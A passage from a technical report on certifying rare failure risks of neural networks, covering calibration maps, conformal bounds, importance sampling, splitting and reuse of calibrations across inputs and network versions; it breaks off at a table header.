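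The stopping rule would be easy to adapt. The developer could add calibration images until the average prediction stops changing noticeably, then spend the rest of the budget on the correction. The correction is harder to transfer. Booth and Renganathan use simulations that always give the same result for the same input, and they advise against inserting noisy results into the estimate in this way. References from splitting are noisy. Choosing only the most uncertain images also leaves the others unchecked, so if the map confidently but wrongly rates an image safe, the error would remain. Drawing images at random with known probabilities avoids this selection problem.

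Their attempts to train a surrogate only on inputs from the original distribution also failed. Nearly all the inputs were ordinary, so the surrogate learned too little about failures to be useful for choosing better inputs afterwards. A developer who fits the map on random images could have the same problem.

In a later paper, *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, the same researchers, Renganathan and Booth (2026), take the opposite view of importance sampling. They argue that a fixed division into two stages wastes the training runs, because most of them are not used in the final estimate. Their method updates the surrogate and the sampling density after every small batch and uses all the runs for both. It draws most inputs where the surrogate predicts failures, and the rest from the original distribution. The share drawn from the original distribution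 starts at up to 30% and shrinks slowly enough that, in theory, every region is eventually explored. The final estimate is the surrogate's failure probability plus a reweighted correction, much like the correction of the average risk.

On one test function with four separate failure regions, the five starting points missed three of them, but the method had found all four after 45 runs. For a failure probability of 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ on the same function, the estimate settled after about 200 runs. Designs that divided the budget in advance between training and importance sampling stayed inaccurate at every split Renganathan and Booth tried. They didn't compare the new method with their earlier two-stage design, so the results don't show which is better.

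Both papers used problems with two to seven inputs, and Renganathan and Booth warn that their method scales poorly to many inputs, so it can't be applied directly to the pixels of an image. This limitation matters less when the developer is choosing which images to simulate, because the map can predict an image's risk from one input, its cheap estimate.

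## What a calibrated estimate can certify

After calibration and correction, the developer in the running example has a predicted risk for each of the 10,000 images and an estimate of their average risk. A certificate requires an upper limit on risk and a stated chance that the limit is wrong. The developer might want to claim that one particular image's risk is below a limit, that most images' risks are below limits set for each image, or that the average risk is below a limit. Each claim needs different evidence, and a 5% error rate means something different for each.

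| Claim | Main assumptions | Meaning of a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One image's risk is below a limit | Independent noise draws on that image, or a simulation whose moves mix well | If the risk were above the limit, the image would pass at most 5% of the time |
| Most images' risks are below their own bounds | Random calibration images, a map fitted on other images, accurate references | A randomly chosen image exceeds its bound at most 5% of the time |
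| The average risk is below a limit | Random selection with known chances, and a known maximum for each image's risk | At most 5% of calibration samples give a limit below the true average |

Knowing that most images have low risk only loosely constrains the average risk. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, derive bounds on that average. If a share c of the images have risks of at most κ, the average risk is at least κ(1 − c) and at most κc + (1 − c). With κ = 10⁻⁶ and c = 95%, the average can be anywhere from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to about 5%. The upper bound is high because the network might always fail on the other 5% of images.

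### Testing one image

Certifying a single image requires simulation passes on that image, because the calibration set shows how often the map is badly wrong, but not whether it is wrong about a particular image that hasn't been simulated.

The simplest test is the exact binomial test. Mu and Lim prefer it to approximations because those can mislead when the sample is small or the risk is close to zero. When there are no failures, it gives the exact formula that the rule of three approximates, so showing that the risk is below 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence needs about three million passes. The splitting test by Tit and colleagues needs far fewer, but its error rate assumes that its sampling moves are perfect.

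If the developer tests all 10,000 images at 95% confidence each, some certificates may be false. To keep the chance of any false certificate below 5%, each test needs an error rate of 5% divided by 10,000. This raises the number of clean passes required per image from 3 million to 12 million.

The binomial test also requires the developer to fix the number of passes in advance. Suppose the developer instead runs batches of three million passes until one batch is clean. If the risk is just above 10⁻⁶, each batch has a 5% chance of being clean, so 20 batches have a 64% chance of producing a false certificate.

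*PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) describes a test that lets the developer check the result after every pass, given a tolerated failure rate τ and an error rate δ.

1. Change the image at random, for example by rotating or blurring it, and run the network.
2. Count the result as stable if no class's probability has moved by as much as half the original gap between the two most probable classes. The label can't change in that case.
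3. After n passes, compute the stable share and the margin ε = √{[0.6 ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8]/n}.
4. Certify the image if the stable share minus ε is at least 1 − τ. Refuse if the share plus ε is below 1 − τ. Otherwise, continue.

The log₁.₁ n term accounts for the repeated checking. Zhang and colleagues tested four large image networks on 500 ImageNet photos with τ = 5%. At an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰, the test averaged between 2,400 and 10,000 passes per photo, depending on the network and the type of change. It certified 54% of the photos for a ResNet-50 under rotation.

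PRoA is unsuitable for rare failures because its margin shrinks only as 1/√n, even if no failures occur. For a failure-rate limit of τ = 5% and an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰, it requires about 6,900 passes without a failure, while a binomial test with a fixed sample size requires 449. For a limit of 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence, PRoA would need about 7 × 10¹² such passes, while the binomial test would need three million.

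### A conformal bound for most images

Conformal prediction uses the errors on the calibration set to compute an upper bound for every other image. It doesn't assume that the errors follow any particular distribution. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) argues that certifying a surrogate in fields such as aerospace requires a range around each prediction, not just a measure of its overall error.

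With 200 random calibration images and a target of 95%, the developer can build the bound in four steps.

1. Fit the map on other images, so that the calibration errors are not artificially small.
2. Divide each calibration image's reference by its prediction.
3. Sort the 200 ratios and take the 191st smallest.
4. Multiply the prediction of every other image by this ratio.

This works because, if the developer simulated one more random image, its ratio would be equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined order. The chance that it is no higher than the 191st smallest calibration ratio is therefore at least 191/201, or 95.02%. Using the 190th would give only 94.5%. In general, for n calibration images and an error rate γ, the developer rounds (n + 1)(1 − γ) up to a whole number k and uses the kth smallest ratio.

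If the log residuals are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the 191st ratio is about 5.2. An image with a predicted risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷ then gets a bound of about 10⁻⁶. If the standard deviation is instead a factor of 10, the ratio is about 44.

The 95% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. The ratio from one particular set will usually cover between 92% and 98% of images. A developer who wants more certainty can use the 196th smallest ratio, about 7.1 in the normal example, which covers at least 95% of images for 97% of calibration sets.

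With 200 calibration images, the developer gets the highest possible coverage, 200/201 or 99.5%, by using the largest ratio. Coverage of 99.99% would take 9,999 calibration images, practically the whole test set.

### Risk among the uncovered images

About 490 of the 9,800 unsimulated images will have risks above their bounds, and the developer won't know which ones. These are the images whose risks the map underestimates most, so they can account for much more than 5% of the average risk. If the residuals in natural log risk are normal with standard deviation s and independent of the predictions, these images account for a fraction Φ(s − 1.645) of the average risk. This is 26% for s = 1 and 74% for s = 2.3, which corresponds to a factor of ten in risk.

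In these normal examples, the average bound is still higher than the average risk. Conformal prediction doesn't guarantee this, because it puts no limit on how far an uncovered image's risk can exceed its bound. If all 490 uncovered images always failed, the average risk would be about 5%.

The uncovered images may also be the ones that matter most. Suppose the map is accurate except for the 5% of images with the highest predicted risks. The bounds could then fail for all of those images and still cover 95% overall. The developer can reduce this danger by grouping the images by predicted risk and computing a separate ratio for each group. Each group needs at least 19 random calibration images for 95% coverage, and with exactly 19 the developer must use the largest ratio among them.

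The same problem arises when a developer applies conformal prediction to the inputs of a single item. *AK-MCS-C2* (2026) uses it to calibrate a kriging surrogate of an engineering system, then uses the calibrated uncertainty to bound the failure probability. Even if the conformal intervals cover 99% of ordinary inputs, the remaining 1% could contain every failure, so the coverage guarantee alone can't establish a failure probability of 10⁻⁶.

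### Calibration images drawn by predicted risk

The conformal argument requires the new image to come from the same distribution as the calibration images. This condition fails if the developer drew the calibration images in proportion to predicted risk, which is a good way to estimate the average.

Suppose failures are common on half of the images and rare on the other half, and the log residuals have a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first half and 2 in the second. Drawing images by predicted risk selects almost only those with common failures, so the 191st ratio is about 2.3. That ratio covers 95% of the images with common failures but only 66% of those with rare ones, or about 80% overall.

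To fix this, the developer weights each ratio by 1/f, where f is the image's predicted risk. The total weight includes the new image as well as the calibration images. The developer sorts the calibration images from smallest ratio to largest and takes the first ratio at which their accumulated weight reaches 95% of the total. If the new image alone has more than 5% of the total weight, the method gives no finite bound.

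In the idealised population whose log risks have a standard deviation of 3, the weights are so uneven that 200 images drawn this way give less information about a typical image than one random draw. Calibrating on the uniform draws is better, and the developer should include these anyway to guard against images wrongly rated safe. If a quarter of the 200 draws are uniform, the developer has 50 random images and uses the 49th smallest ratio, which is about 5.8 for a standard deviation of 1.

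### Adding the simulation error

The bounds so far apply to the reference estimate from simulating the image, which may differ from the true risk. *RRISE* (2026) accounts for this difference. It uses a surrogate to predict an image's most probable label under Gaussian noise and that label's probability. For each calibration image, it draws noise samples and computes a Clopper–Pearson limit, an exact binomial confidence limit, with error rate β. It then calibrates the predictions against these limits with a conformal error rate γ. The total error rate is at most β + γ.

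The developer can do the same with upper limits on risks. Allowing a 1% chance of error for the simulation and 4% for the conformal step keeps the total at 5%. The developer replaces each reference with its 99% upper limit before dividing by the prediction, then takes the 193rd smallest ratio. The 1% doesn't have to be divided among the 200 images, because the proof requires only one limit to hold, the one from an imagined simulation of the new image.

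For a risk of 10⁻⁶, log residuals with a standard deviation of 1, and references from the Last Particle algorithm, this raises the ratio from about 5.2 to 7.7 with 1,000 particles and to about 15 with 100. Using many rough simulations is therefore less suitable for this claim than for estimating the average, where unbiased noise largely cancels out.

Clopper–Pearson limits require plain sampling, and 100,000 passes without a failure give a 99% upper limit of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ on the failure probability. A developer who wants bounds near 10⁻⁶ has to use splitting or importance sampling, whose error rates don't account for failure regions that the sampling missed.

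### The average risk without assumptions

Suppose the developer simulates 200 random images and finds a risk of practically zero for all of them. The exact formula behind the rule of three applies to images as well as passes, so at 95% confidence the developer can't rule out that 1.5% of the images, or about 150, always fail, which would make the average risk 1.5%. More passes on the same 200 images wouldn't lower this bound. Low predicted risks for the other images wouldn't either, because the developer has assumed nothing about how wrong those predictions might be.

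Hoeffding's inequality leads to a similar result when the references aren't all zero. For n independent values between 0 and 1, the true mean exceeds the sample mean by more than

√(ln(1/α)/(2n))

with probability at most α. For 200 images and α = 5%, this margin is 0.087, or 87,000 times a risk of 10⁻⁶. Reducing the margin to 10⁻⁶ would take 1.5 × 10¹² images.

Plain sampling performs much better here because it can include every image. If the developer spread the calibration set's 2 × 10⁷ passes evenly over the 10,000 images and saw no failures, the upper limit on the average risk would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. This result requires no map and no assumption about rare-event simulation. If the average risk were 10⁻⁶, the developer would expect about 20 failures, and observing 20 would give an upper limit of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

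If only the average risk is needed, calibration is therefore worthwhile mainly when the risk is too small for plain sampling to detect within the budget. At a risk of 10⁻⁶, drawing images by predicted risk can also reduce the error, to about 9% in the idealised population from 22% with plain sampling, but the 9% figure depends on the map.

### Limits on how wrong the map can be

Financial auditors have a similar problem when they check a few transactions to estimate the total error in a company's accounts. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar and Xu, 2023) constructs confidence limits for the misstated share of the total and uses predictions to choose which transactions to check. The limits remain valid even if the predictions are uninformative, but they are for a weighted average, in which a small transaction can have only a small effect. An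 image's true risk has no comparable maximum below 1, so an image with a predicted risk of 10⁻¹⁰ might still fail every time.

The developer could get a useful limit by proving that no image's true risk is more than B times its predicted risk. If F is the average prediction, the average risk is then at most BF, even before any simulation. To lower this limit, the developer can draw 200 images in proportion to predicted risk and measure their ratios of true to predicted risk. These ratios lie between 0 and B, so Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of

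F × (average ratio + 0.087B).

The table assumes an average prediction of 10⁻⁶, accurate references and an average ratio of 1.

| Proven cap B | Limit before simulation | Limit with 200 images |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² | 8.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

The calibration set can't establish the cap, because the worst image may not be in it. Proving a cap for a linearised estimate would require bounding how much the decision boundaries bend and ruling out other failure regions. The developer could guarantee a cap by raising every prediction to at least 10⁻⁶, since no risk exceeds 1, but B would then be a million and the margin would again be at least 0.087.

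A sound upper bound for every image would also be enough, because the average of these bounds is an upper bound on the average risk, with no sampling error from the choice of images. The probabilistic verifier by Wang and Tsiotras could provide such bounds, though they tested it only for much higher risks. At lower risks, a single unresolved image is a serious problem because the only safe bound for it is 1. If the verifier times out on one image in 10,000, that image adds 10⁻⁴ to the average. The developer would have to test such images separately.

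*Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (Bousquet, 2024) reviews two other ways to get sound bounds. One uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the score can change as the input changes. The developer divides the input space into cubes and computes the score at the centre of each. If the score is far enough from the failure threshold, the inputs in that cube must either all be safe or all fail. Otherwise, the developer divides the cube again.

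With d input dimensions, the gap between the upper and lower bounds after n evaluations is at most proportional to n^(−1/(d−1)), and no method can improve on this rate under the same general assumptions. Halving the guaranteed gap takes twice as many evaluations in two dimensions, but 2³⁰⁷¹ times as many for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions.

The other approach requires monotonicity, meaning that increasing any input always moves the score in the same direction or leaves it unchanged. One safe input then proves that a whole region is safe. Bousquet collects results in which 200 runs of a four-input hydraulic model gave an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for a risk of 10⁻⁴, and 300 runs of a six-input test function gave 1.2 × 10⁻² for a risk of 10⁻³. Image classifiers aren't monotone, because brightening a pixel can make failure more likely in one image and less likely in another.

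### Normal intervals and skewed errors

The normal-approximation intervals from prediction-powered inference are much narrower than Hoeffding's because their width is based on the spread of the prediction errors in the sample. They are unreliable when a few images account for most of the risk. Suppose one image in a thousand has a risk of 10⁻³ and the others never fail, so the average risk is 10⁻⁶. Suppose also that the map predicts a negligible risk for every image. A random sample of 200 images contains none of the risky ones 82% of the time. The prediction errors in that sample are then all practically zero, and so are the estimate and its standard error. As a result, the nominal 95% interval contains the true average only about 18% of the time.

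Drawing images by predicted risk reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the idealised population, the ratios of true to predicted risk are log-normal with s = 1. Samples without any of the largest ratios give both a low estimate and a low standard error, so upper limits are too low too often. With 200 images, a standard approximation that accounts for skewness puts the error rate of a nominal 95% upper limit at about 10% instead of 5%. The error rate would be higher for a less accurate map.

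### Enclosing the failure region

Some methods aim to overestimate the risk. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) learn a region that contains every failure and estimate that region's probability. Their method, Deep-PrAE, assumes a form of monotonicity in which any input at least as large in every coordinate as a failing input also fails.

1. Collect inputs with any rare-event sampler and run the system on each to see whether it fails.
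2. For each safe input, draw the box with that input at one corner and the origin at the opposite corner. Under the monotonicity assumption, everything in the box is safe.
3. Train a small ReLU network to separate the failures from the safe inputs. Then lower its threshold for predicting failure until the region it classifies as safe lies entirely within the boxes.
4. Find the dominating points of the region classified as failing, and estimate its probability by importance sampling around those points.

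The last step runs only the small classifier, so it needs no further runs of the system. The theorem requires monotone failures, normally distributed inputs, and a learned region that importance sampling around its dominating points can handle efficiently. Under these conditions, the estimate falls below (1 − ε)p with probability at most δ, where the developer chooses the tolerance ε and the error rate δ. The sample size needed for the last step grows only as a power of ln(1/p). A poor classifier raises the estimate, but the guarantee still holds.

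Arief and colleagues first tested Deep-PrAE on a two-dimensional problem with probabilities as small as 4 × 10⁻²⁴. The true value always lay between Deep-PrAE's lower and upper bounds. Importance sampling with a single normal distribution was about 50% too low because it missed one of two dominating points, yet its reported relative error was mostly below 5%. Adaptive multilevel splitting was 30% to 40% too low. Using the boxes directly, without a classifier, also gave valid bounds, but the upper bound was up to a hundred times higher than Deep-PrAE's.

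In the second test, a simulated car followed another whose driver accelerated and braked at random, which gave 15 random inputs. Arief and colleagues estimate that checking whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸ would take Deep-PrAE about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling. But they describe this system as only close to monotone, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Plain sampling found no crashes, so there was no independent value to check the bounds against.

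The boxes would be of little use for images even if image networks were monotone. Suppose an image is safe with noise in each of its 3,072 values that is higher than 99.9% of possible noise values. The chance that a new noise draw is lower in all 3,072 is 0.999³⁰⁷², or about 5%, so one such box would leave about 95% of the noise in the region that might fail. Arief and colleagues suggest learning a transformation of the inputs that makes failures monotone, but they haven't tested this.

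### Conservative surrogates

Another way to be cautious is to shift a surrogate towards failure. Bousquet describes a method by Ducoffe and colleagues for systems that fail when a score drops below a threshold. The developer compares the surrogate with the real system on n random test inputs, finds its largest overestimate of the score, and subtracts that amount from all its predictions. With probability 1 − α, the shifted surrogate then overestimates the score on at most a share

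(C/n) ln(n/α)

of all inputs, where C is a constant below 6.

The developer must add this share to the shifted surrogate's failure probability to get an upper limit, because every input in the share might be a missed failure. If C is 6, reducing the share to 10⁻⁶ with α = 5% would take about 130 million runs of the real system, which is more than plain sampling needs to measure a risk of that size with 10% error.

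Bousquet tested shifted surrogates on a function with a known failure probability, using very small neural networks and treating the surrogate's failure probability as the upper limit. For a true probability of 0.1 with two inputs, the average limit was 0.112, and 8% of the limits were too low. For a true probability of 10⁻³ with four inputs, the average limit was 6.2 × 10⁻³, more than six times the true value, yet 34% of the limits were too low. A large average safety margin therefore doesn't imply that few limits are too low.

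A related method fits the surrogate and its shift together. It requires the surrogate to predict at least as many failures as the training data contain, at every failure threshold. In the examples Bousquet lists, where the true probabilities are 5% to 10%, none of the limits were below the true probability, and the highest was twice the true value. At a risk of 10⁻⁶, an ordinary training sample would contain no failures, so the requirement would have little effect at that level.

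### Uncertainty about the noise

All of these certificates apply to a stated distribution of inputs. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where a developer knows how large the noise can be but not how it is distributed. Its estimator searches for the noise distribution within that limit that causes the most failures. It represents the distribution as a mixture of normal components, trains a small network to adjust them, and then measures the failure rate by plain sampling.

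When a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was tested with noise of up to about 6% of the pixel range, uniform noise changed 2.8% of correct classifications, while noise drawn from the learned distribution changed 23.7%. A certificate based on uniform noise could therefore understate the risk more than eightfold if the real noise resembled the learned distribution.

The estimator is conservative compared with a fixed choice such as uniform noise, but it doesn't give an upper limit on the risk. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that using a finite mixture may leave a gap between their estimate and the true worst case. Their results suggest that the search also misses the worst noise. The worst image-dependent noise should be at least as harmful as the worst image-independent noise, because the first category includes the second. Yet for this ResNet-18, the search found a failure rate of 15.8% for image-dependent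 noise and 26.8% for image-independent noise. A developer can use such a search to show that a certificate's noise assumption is too optimistic, but not that it is cautious enough.

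## Using a calibration on new inputs, other networks and rarer failures

The calibration set takes about 95% of the compute in the running example, so the developer will want to reuse the map. But new photos may come from a different camera, the developer may retrain the network, and an improved network may fail more rarely than the old one did on any calibration image. Any of these changes can make the map wrong while the low-compute estimates still look ordinary.

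### The condition for reuse

The map stays valid as long as P(p | q), the distribution of true risks p among images with the same estimate q, does not change. P(q) may change, so a larger share of risky images in a new set does not by itself invalidate the map if q is higher for those images.

Inputs that look alike don't guarantee this. Suppose the developer uses the Taylor estimator, which assumes independent noise on every pixel, and a new camera produces noise that is equally strong but correlated between neighbouring pixels. The estimator uses only the margin, the gradient and σ, so q stays the same. If the correlated noise moves the margin 25% more than independent noise would, an image with an estimated b of 5 has a true b of 4. Its risk is then 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 110 times the estimated 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

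A different mix of images can also break the condition. Suppose the true risk equals q for daytime photos and 10q for night photos. If half of the calibration images at each q are night photos, the map predicts their mean risk, 5.5q. In a new set with 90% night photos, the mean is 9.1q, so the map is 40% too low, even though the relation between q and the true risk is unchanged within each group. The developer can avoid this by fitting a separate factor for each group, but that takes more calibration images.

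### New input distributions

Wu and Hilton fitted a separate correction for every combination of method and input distribution, so their results don't show how well one correction would work on several distributions. The losses Parulekar and Liu report for uncorrected estimates give some indication of this. Quadratic Logit Decomposition usually overestimates, and when it overestimates by a large factor m, the Itakura–Saito loss is close to ln m − 1. If nearly all the errors are overestimates, the average losses imply the following typical factors.

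| Input strings | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 120 | 60 | – |
| Python code starting with "if" | 310 | 370 | 170 |
| Python code ending with a colon | 560 | 360 | 170 |
| Spanish text | 700 | 400 | 480 |
| CamelCase code | 1,300 | – | 370 |

The dashes mark averages dominated by large underestimates. On the one-layer model, a map fitted to English words would divide every estimate by about 120 and leave the estimates for CamelCase code about eleven times too high. A map fitted to CamelCase code would make the estimates for English words too low by the same factor.

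Parulekar and Liu also tested how the tails of the fitted activation distribution affect GA-AMLS, their splitting method, using 12 tokens from each of three input distributions. On hexadecimal strings, a normal fit gave estimates at least a thousand times too low for 92% of the tokens. The heavier-tailed fit they normally use reduced this to 8%, and an even heavier-tailed fit reduced it to zero. The choice of fit made little difference on English words or on Python code ending with a colon. A developer who had checked the method only on English words would have missed the failures on hexadecimal strings.

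Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to a fixed question. Innocent rewording of the question could shift that probability by several orders of magnitude, so a reference estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another. Predictions for whole sets of questions were more reliable. Like Jones and colleagues, they used extreme-value theory, and could accurately predict the average and worst-case risk on unseen questions from the estimates on an evaluation set.

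### Retrained and larger networks

The errors in the table above also vary with network size. For Python code ending with a colon, the typical overestimate falls from a factor of 560 on the one-layer model to 170 on the four-layer model. A map fitted on the smaller model would therefore make estimates for the larger one about three times too low. The ranking of methods can also change with size, as it did for Wu and Hilton's two importance samplers. Parulekar and Liu note that nobody has tested whether GA-AMLS's errors follow the same pattern in models of modern size.

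Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five larger language models with safety training. For each question, they compared one answer generated by always picking the most probable next token with 10,000 answers sampled at random.

| Model | Questions with a harmful single answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
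| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If the single answer is the measurement being calibrated, the correction factor for Llama-3.1-8B is 46. That factor would predict 46% for Phi-4, compared with the measured 27.1%, and an impossible 764% for Llama-3.2-1B. Part of the mismatch may be chance, because 1.0% of 313 questions is only three questions.

None of these experiments fitted a map on one network and applied it to another. They show that the relation between the low-compute estimate and the true risk can differ between networks, but not how much it would change after a light retraining, which is probably the most common case.

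### Choosing tests with an old predictor

Reusing an old predictor to choose tests is safer than reusing it to estimate risk. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) reused predictors to choose tests for two kinds of agent, which are networks that control something step by step. One drove a simulated racing car and failed if the car hit a wall. The other kept a simulated human body standing and failed if the body fell. An item here is a starting condition, such as the shape of the track or the body's initial pose.

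After about 300,000 episodes of training, the median standing agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Random tests would have produced too few falls to train a predictor. But earlier versions of the agent had failed much more often, and the training records already contained those failures. Uesato and colleagues used the records to train a small network that predicts the probability of failure, f, from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. They then estimated the final agent's risk in four steps.

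1. Draw starting conditions at random, and accept each with probability √f.
2. Run the final agent on every accepted one, and record 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.
3. Divide each result by √f.
4. Average the results and multiply by Z, the mean of √f over a large random sample of starting conditions. Computing Z doesn't require running the agent.

The square root gives the lowest variance when the same starting condition can lead to either success or failure. As with images drawn by predicted risk, the estimate is unbiased even if f is inaccurate, as long as f is above zero wherever the agent can fail. This is because steps 3 and 4 exactly cancel the change in how often each starting condition enters the test.

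Multiplying f by a constant doesn't change how tests are chosen, because the constant cancels. Suppose an agent fails with probability 10⁻³ from the hardest 1% of starting conditions and 10⁻⁷ from the rest. A predictor learned from weaker agents gives 0.1 and 10⁻⁵, which are both 100 times too high. When this predictor is used to choose tests, about half of them use hard starting conditions, and the estimate needs about 25 times fewer runs than random testing for the same accuracy. The factor of 100 would matter if the predictor were used as a direct estimate of risk, so a calibration map has to get the absolute level of risk right as well as the relative risks.

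Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes they needed to estimate the true risk to within a factor of three 95% of the time. The predictor reduced this from 11,000 to 750 for the driving agent and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the standing agent. To find a single failure, they drew 1,000 or 10,000 starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest f, and repeated this until it failed. The median driving agent failed after about 5 episodes instead of 1,000, and the median standing agent after 33 instead of 110,000. Finding a fall by the standing agent was 61 times faster than with random testing, including the 70 minutes spent training the predictor.

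The method depends on the weaker agents' failures being related to the final agent's. If f is far too low for some starting conditions, the estimate will usually be too low, as it is when a map wrongly rates images safe. Uesato and colleagues argue that predictors trained on weaker agents tend to overestimate, which makes this less likely. They also suggest running plain sampling alongside the method and using its result if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the number of runs compared with plain sampling alone. Repeating only the starting conditions that had caused failures in training was less reliable, because the final agent may have learned to handle all of them and still fail on others.

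*Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (2020) applies the same idea to systems that developers test again after each revision. It starts each search for failures from what the search learned on earlier versions, and reports potentially large savings on four tasks in grid worlds and simulated driving. Angell and colleagues also reuse part of their search. For each language model, they use 10% of the questions to choose the settings of one harmful version, then sample from that version for every question. Poorly suited settings make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

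### Failures rarer than any in the calibration set

An improved network may have many images whose low-compute risk estimates fall below the calibrated range. The relation between these estimates and the simulation results may change there, which is a greater danger than random error in the fitted line. The random error grows slowly outside the range. With 200 calibration images spread evenly over four decades of q and a residual standard deviation s = 1, the line's standard error is about 15% at the end of the range and 29% two decades beyond it.

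For example, suppose each image has two separate failure regions. The estimate, q, measures the first exactly but misses the second, which has a probability of 10⁻⁷, so the true risk is q + 10⁻⁷. If q is above 10⁻⁵ for every calibration image, the error is at most 1% and the residuals are small. But at q = 10⁻⁹, the true risk is about a hundred times the estimate. As a network improves, the failures that the estimate can detect may disappear first, leaving mostly those it can't.

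The error can also change steadily as events become rarer. Parulekar and Liu found that Quadratic Logit Decomposition overestimates probabilities most for the rarest tokens. Judging from their losses on the four-layer model, it typically overestimates by a factor of about 50 for tokens with probabilities above 5 × 10⁻⁷, and about 2,500 for those between 10⁻⁹ and 5 × 10⁻⁹. Dividing every estimate by 50 would leave the estimates for the rarer group about 50 times too high. A map with a fitted slope would do better only if the slope stayed the same in the rarer range.

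The results for GA-AMLS are more encouraging. Parulekar and Liu chose its settings using less rare tokens, but its loss didn't grow steadily with rarity on any of the three models. This shows that an estimator's settings can carry over to rarer events, although the experiment didn't include a fitted calibration map.

A cautious developer can assign every image below the calibrated range the predicted risk at the lower end of that range. This assumes only that these images are no riskier on average than those at the lower end. If that predicted risk is 10⁻⁷ and 3,000 of the 10,000 images fall below the range, they add at most 3 × 10⁻⁸ to the average risk. The rule is less useful for certifying single images, because no image can then have a predicted risk below 10⁻⁷.

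To extend the range, the developer has to simulate images beyond it. Gao and Karniadakis (2026) take a similar approach to engineering simulations in *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation*. They fit a neural-network surrogate to ordinary inputs, then move the sampling towards failure in stages. At each stage, they run the slow simulation on a few new inputs that are near the predicted failure boundary and differ from those already tested, then refit the surrogate. On problems with up to 100 input dimensions, this was about as accurate as importance sampling with the slow simulation alone and needed far fewer slow runs. A developer could extend a calibration map in the same way, by a factor of ten in risk at a time, and stop when new reference estimates no longer agree with the predictions.

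### Networks selected for a low estimate

Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a network, applies an old map to all of them, and keeps the one with the lowest predicted average risk. Suppose also that the logarithm of the true average risk and the map's error in predicting it each vary between versions with a standard deviation of 1. The predictions then have a standard deviation of √2, and the lowest of 100 normal values is typically 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the chosen version appears about 35 times safer than a typical one. Half of this difference on the logarithmic scale is error, so the version is only about 6 times safer, and the map's prediction of its risk is too low by a factor of about 6. This factor would be about 3 with 10 versions and about 10 with 1,000.

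Training directly for a low estimate can do more damage. In the earlier Taylor estimator example, the gradient has a length of 4 and b is 5. Suppose the developer penalises long gradients during training, and the gradient at the image shrinks to 3.2 while the failing inputs stay where they were. The estimator now gives b = 6.25 and a risk of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the true risk is still 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, about 1,400 times higher. In practice, the penalty may also move the failing inputs further away, but the developer can't tell from the estimate how much of the drop in estimated risk is real.

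Wu and Hilton propose training a model to lower its estimated probability of an unwanted output, although they don't test this. With importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training, because the developer finds inputs that cause the output and trains on them. The remaining failures are then likely to be ones the search can't find. With Quadratic Logit Decomposition, training could lower the estimate without a search. It could also make the two parts of the activation more dependent on each other, which the estimate doesn't account for.

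In both cases, the developer can fix the problem by running new reference simulations on the final network, after all training and selection. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 1, ten random images determine the map's typical error to within a factor of about 1.4, which is enough to reveal an error of 6. Simulating them takes a million passes, 5% of the number used for the original calibration set. If the developer rejects the network because of the results and trains another, that network needs new test images, because reusing the same ten would start selecting for low risk on those images.

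Training can also weaken the reference simulation. Splitting works only if the scores rise towards failure, and a gradient penalty may flatten them. The developer should therefore include some plain sampling. If the average risk is 10⁻⁶, ten million plain passes spread over all the images would produce about ten failures.

Uesato and colleagues kept selection and measurement separate when they compared 50 versions of the standing agent. Under plain sampling, 36 versions never failed, so the test couldn't rank them. With the predictor, they picked a version more than three times as reliable as the plain-sampling choice. They confirmed this with 160,000 separate random episodes per version, which took 231 processor-days in total. Reliability didn't rise steadily during training, so the latest version wasn't necessarily the safest.

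### A procedure for checking the map

The following check uses 60 new reference simulations, or 6 × 10⁶ passes in the running example.

1. Divide the images into three groups by predicted risk and draw 20 at random from each. Don't use these images to fit the map.
2. Simulate them with the same settings as the calibration set. Fewer particles would widen the residuals even if the map were still right.
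3. Plot each residual, ln r − ln f(q), against the predicted risk. Plotting it against the reference r would create a false upward trend, because a reference that is too high by chance also has a high residual.
4. Compute the mean residual in each group. For s = 1 its standard error is 0.22, so a mean beyond ±0.45, a factor of about 1.6, suggests that the map has changed. With three groups, this gives a false alarm about one time in eight.
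5. Write down the conditions under which the map applies, including the network version, the noise distribution, the cheap estimator and its number of passes, the simulation settings, and the lowest and highest predicted risks that the references cover.

The developer should repeat the check whenever one of these conditions changes. The pattern of the residuals then determines how much of the map to replace.

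| Residuals | Response |
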